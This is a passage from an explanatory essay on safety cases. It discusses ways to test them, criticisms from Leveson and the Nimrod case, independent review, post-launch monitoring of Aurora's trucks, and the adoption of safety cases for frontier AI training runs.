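A more useful experiment would put known faults into realistic safety cases and give them to several groups of reviewers. One group could use a checklist, another could search for defeaters, and a third could review the same tests and designs without a structured argument. Researchers could then count the serious faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. This would show whether the argument helps people find problems they would otherwise miss, though it wouldn't measure accidents.

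One of the most influential criticisms comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, and that engineers should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. Her objection fits the Nimrod well, and it also applies to a developer that announces a launch date and then asks its employees to find support for the remaining claims.

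Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that searching for defeaters gives engineers the task Leveson wants them to have. This is a good answer if the people searching have time, independence and the power to delay a launch. A separate team with its own access to test data and no responsibility for the launch date is more likely to raise doubts that would be expensive to resolve.

A second criticism is that companies produce paperwork instead of improving the product. Preparing hundreds of claims takes engineers away from other work, and a large document can discourage close reading. But the process can lead to changes in the product, such as a better sensor or a lower speed limit. A regulator could ask the developer to list the design changes that resulted from its safety case. If the developer can't name any, the regulator should look more closely, although the design may have been unusually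 good from the start.

The third concern is that developers judge their own work. Independent review reduces this problem, though an outside company can also fail, as the Nimrod's adviser did. A regulator can choose the reviewer, set the scope of the review and require access to the evidence, even if the developer pays. Publishing the results would also let other experts challenge them. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect designs and security information, but they can do so without keeping every acceptance criterion and accepted risk secret.

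Monitoring after launch checks safety without relying only on the original argument. Aurora tracks safety performance indicators, measurements such as how often its trucks brake hard, which can warn of higher risk before a crash. Suppose a fleet normally brakes hard 10 times per 100,000 miles, and the rate rises to 25 after an update. Chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000, so engineers should investigate even if nobody has been hurt. The cause might be worse software, heavier traffic or a harmless change in how they count hard braking.

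Indicators help only if they measure the right thing. Tracking hard braking would not have revealed the school bus problem, because the cars failed to stop. The developer must also decide in advance which results would make it restrict the service. Aurora may ground its test fleet when an employee reports a danger, but an outsider would need to know how often and how quickly reports lead to a grounding to judge whether the policy works.

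AI developers outside the vehicle industry have begun adopting safety cases without waiting for better evidence that they work. Anthropic has published sketches of arguments for advanced AI models, Google DeepMind includes safety case reviews in its framework for dangerous capabilities, and the British government's AI Security Institute has worked on templates. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs. Nobody can test the finished model before such a run, so the developer would have to rely on results from earlier models, limits on what the new one can access during training, and a commitment to stop if tests along the way reveal a danger. Reviewers would need to see those test results, because a case approved before training could be out of date before the run ends.
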